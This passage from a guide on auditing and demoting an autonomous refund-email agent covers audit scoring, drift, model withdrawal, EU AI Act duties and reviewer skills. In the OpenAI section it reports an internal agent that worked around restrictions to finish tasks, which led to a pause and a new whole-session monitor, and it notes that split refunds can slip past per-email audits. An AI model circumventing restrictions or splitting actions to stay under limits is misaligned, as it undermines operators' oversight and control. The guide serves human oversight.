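The points come from the two error rates that the shop wants to tell apart. At a rate of 1%, auditors find an average of 0.14 serious errors a week, so the score tends to fall by about 0.6 points a week. At 5%, they find 0.7, and the score tends to rise by about 1.1. The method is closely related to Wald's sequential test, where one error would outweigh about 2.9 clean weeks. The shop can round this to three. The main difference is that the shop's score can't go below 0. Without that floor, a year of clean audits would push the score so low that the agent could do badly for months before it climbed back to 0.

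#### False alarms against delay

A lower alarm limit catches real deterioration sooner but produces more false alarms. The following averages assume independent errors, auditors who catch 70% of them, and a score of 0 when the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%.

| Checks | Alarm at | Time between false alarms | Time to detect the jump | Emails with serious errors sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
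| 20 a week | 2 (any error found) | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 39 |
| 20 a week | 5 | 76 weeks | 5 weeks | 96 |
| 20 a week | 8 | 8 years | 8 weeks | 152 |
| 80 a week, scored in batches of 20 | 8 | 2 years | 2 weeks | 38 |

With 20 checks a week, the shop can have few false alarms or a short delay, but not both. Doing 80 checks a week allows both but takes two more hours of reading.

If the shop can afford only 20 checks, the right limit depends on how often it expects the agent to deteriorate. Suppose each false alarm costs a week of full review, or €800 at €2 an email, and each serious error costs €150. Compared with a limit of 5, acting on every error costs about €4,900 a year in extra false alarms and saves about €8,500 each time the agent deteriorates, so it is worthwhile if that happens more than about once every 20 months. An operator who can't estimate this frequency could start by acting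 on every error and raise the limit after a year without deterioration.

Errors that share a cause can set off a false alarm. If three audited emails are about the same faulty kettle, the shop might count them once in the score and deal with the kettle separately.

### Finding out what changed

An alarm shows that something has probably gone wrong, but doesn't identify the cause. Drift is a change over time in the cases, the model or the standard that makes earlier evidence less applicable. A change in one of the agent's tools also makes that evidence less applicable. Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability come from changing what surrounds the model, so a careless edit to the order lookup could plausibly do as much damage as switching to a worse model.

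Three quick tests help separate the causes. The auditors can regrade the fixed set of old drafts to see whether they have become stricter. The shop can run the agent on its regression set with the saved lookup results, which tests the model and prompt without the live tools. It can then repeat the run on the test copy of its order system, using the current version of each tool.

| Cause | What the tests show | Response |
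|---|---|---|
| New kinds of case | Saved cases still pass, and the live faults are in unfamiliar emails | Send those emails to people, add what the prompt lacks, and start a new count for them |
| A changed model | Saved cases fail even with the saved lookup results | Return to the earlier version if possible, or put every task back under review |
| A changed tool | Saved cases pass with the saved results but fail with the current tools | Stop the tasks that use the tool until a developer has fixed it |
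| A changed standard | Auditors reject old drafts that they used to accept | If the change was deliberate, update the prompt and regrade; if not, clarify the written bar |

More than one of these can happen at once, for example when the shop starts selling gift cards and a developer changes the order lookup to handle them. The saved cases can also be out of date. If they all come from last year, the agent may pass every one while failing on this year's returns policy.

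It helps to record which criterion each faulty email failed, because an operator who watches only the average score can easily miss a weak criterion. When Weber and Taneja moved their system to new topics, it averaged 0.93 but scored only 0.77 for giving a clear, realistic next step.

The shop can sometimes notice new kinds of case before errors turn up, such as when emails about gift cards start to appear. Sending these cases to people for a few weeks takes little effort.

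### When the provider withdraws a model

An operator who rents a model can run it alongside its successor, as one team interviewed by Pan and colleagues did, but only until the provider withdraws the old model. After that, all the existing counts of reviewed drafts are for an agent the operator can no longer run.

Suppose the provider gives the shop eight weeks' notice. The shop could spend three weeks running the new model on its saved cases and revising the prompt. For the remaining five weeks, the old model would keep answering customers while the new one drafted replies to the same refund emails without sending them. At 60 refunds a week, that gives 300 drafts, just enough to meet the 1% limit if none contains a serious error. Reading the drafts would take two hours a week.

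The schedule gives the shop enough evidence by the day of the switch only if no refund is wrong. If even one is, a person should approve refunds again until the shop has enough evidence. This is necessary even with a stronger model, which may write better replies overall but still apply the voucher rule differently.

A provider may also update a model without changing its name. To guard against this, the shop can use a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one and run the same 20 saved cases every night. The shop first has to learn how many of the 20 results normally change between runs.

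### Watching the agent instead of sampling its work

Anthropic found that experienced users turn off approval more often but also interrupt the agent more. It interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. The company argues that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene rather than on approving every action, so it advises against rules that would require such approval.

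The study gives little evidence about the quality of the agent's work. People stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to go on alone in 7%, so the number of interruptions isn't a count of errors. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. The study also didn't count faults that users missed.

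The study comes closest to measuring quality in a comparison among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, and better models could explain both changes.

Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

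Watching an agent work is more useful for code than for email. Anthropic points out that a programmer can test and compare code before releasing it. A long coding task also leaves time to interrupt the agent, but the shop's agent writes and sends a reply in seconds. Holding each refund for a few hours gives staff a chance to stop it, but for ordinary replies the shop has to rely on the audit sample.

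### What the EU AI Act requires after deployment

The European Union legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a provider must have a documented monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough, and must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article sets no sample size or error rate. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

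The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* says that the organisation using a high-risk system must also monitor its operation, keep logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), adds that the organisation must suspend use of the system if there is a risk, which resembles demotion.

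These duties for users apply from the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the oversight duties in Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The date for Article 72 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. That would be two years before those products have to meet the requirements Article 72 is meant to monitor. Keeping logs for six months is sensible for the shop even without a legal duty, because it needs them to trace an error back to its start.

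### Taking autonomy away again

The shop should decide in advance what triggers a demotion, since a manager who has just got used to the time saved will be tempted to wait for one more week of results. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly had been detected. For refunds, the shop could write down these triggers:

- The CUSUM score reaches its limit.
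- Someone confirms a single error of a kind the shop has decided never to tolerate, such as a refund paid into a stranger's account.
- The model or a tool has changed, and nobody has tested the agent since.
- Nobody has completed the audit for two weeks.

The last trigger applies even though the agent may be doing nothing wrong, because without audits the shop has no current evidence for letting it keep acting alone.

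#### Stopping and undoing

When a trigger goes off, the agent has to lose its permission to act alone at once. The payment system, not the prompt, should enforce this by refusing refunds that no person has approved. The agent can keep drafting, but its drafts go into the review queue. Refunds the shop is still holding stay on hold until someone has read them. More than one person should know how to do this, including at weekends, and the shop should test the procedure before it is needed.

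Next the shop has to find the errors that have already reached customers. The CUSUM score roughly shows where to start, because the deterioration probably began after the score was last at 0. In the example that was week 5, so staff would recheck the 240 refunds from weeks 6 to 9 (60 a week), which would take eight hours. If week 6 already contains many errors, they should go back further. Customers who received too little should get the difference and an apology. Whether to ask for an overpayment back is a business decision, but €5 is hardly worth annoying a customer.

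#### Restoring autonomy

If the shop finds that the agent had got worse and changes the prompt, the old refund record no longer applies. The count starts again, and the shop needs about five more weeks of clean drafts before it restores the agent's autonomy.

The alarm may also have been false. The shop can find this out from the recheck, as long as it leaves out the emails auditors had already read. Those emails set off the alarm, so their error rate will look high even if the agent hasn't changed. If the other refunds contain no more errors than usual and the saved cases still pass, the earlier record still counts, and the shop could restore autonomy within days.

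An agent that moves back and forth between review and autonomy gets another chance to pass by luck each time it is reviewed. After a second demotion for the same fault, the shop should require a longer record before restoring autonomy, or set a hard limit in the payment system. It can also restore autonomy in stages, as in the second phase of Utah's plan, by spending a few weeks checking every refund after it is issued, then going back to checking a sample.

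### How OpenAI paused and restored an internal agent

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes going through most of these steps with a far more capable agent than the shop's. The company had released the model, which works alone for long periods, only to a limited group of its own staff, under monitoring. The model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. Tests before release hadn't revealed this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access.

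OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user. It checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

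The company reported this itself and didn't give the number of situations it replayed or the share of actions the safeguards caught. The model also didn't always try the same thing again, which is a weakness of any replay. The sequence is still a good example for operators, because people were watching before anything went wrong and access was only partly restored.

OpenAI's new monitor examines whole sessions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. The shop's agent could fail in a similar way. If one customer receives four €45 refunds in a month, each is under the €50 limit, and an auditor who reads one email at a time may find nothing wrong. Part of the audit should therefore cover everything the agent has done for a particular customer.

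### Keeping people who can review

Demoting the agent works only if someone can take over. Before the agent acted alone, the shop's reviewers read 400 drafts a week. Now they audit 20 a week, and after a year some will have left and others will have forgotten the details of the voucher rules. New staff will never have handled an ordinary refund and will get a distorted picture of the work, because the agent passes them only the cases it can't deal with.

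It is uncertain how quickly the skill fades, and the loss probably matters less for delivery dates than for refunds. Anthropic suggests that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower, or take a different form, where checking work needs the same expertise as producing it. Losing the people who can do such work also means losing the people who can audit it, and they may be hard to replace quickly. Rao and colleagues report that organisations already struggle to find and train people to oversee AI systems, and one participant warned that a shortage leads to blind spots and overconfidence.

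The shop could have staff answer 20 randomly chosen emails a week without seeing a draft. At five minutes each, this takes an hour and forty minutes. It keeps staff in practice, and the shop can also grade their replies to update the staff error rate it uses as its limit for ordinary faults.

Once a quarter, the shop could also put refunds back under full review for a week and plant some errors among the drafts. If reviewers caught 70% of planted errors at the end of the supervised period and now catch 45%, they need practice before the shop can rely on them if the agent loses permission to issue refunds alone. The exercise would also show whether the review queue still works and how long customers wait.

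The audits and handwritten replies take two hours and twenty minutes of the thirteen hours a week that the shop saved by ending review. If a manager cuts them too, the shop will save that extra time only until the provider withdraws the model, when someone will have to review 400 drafts a week again.
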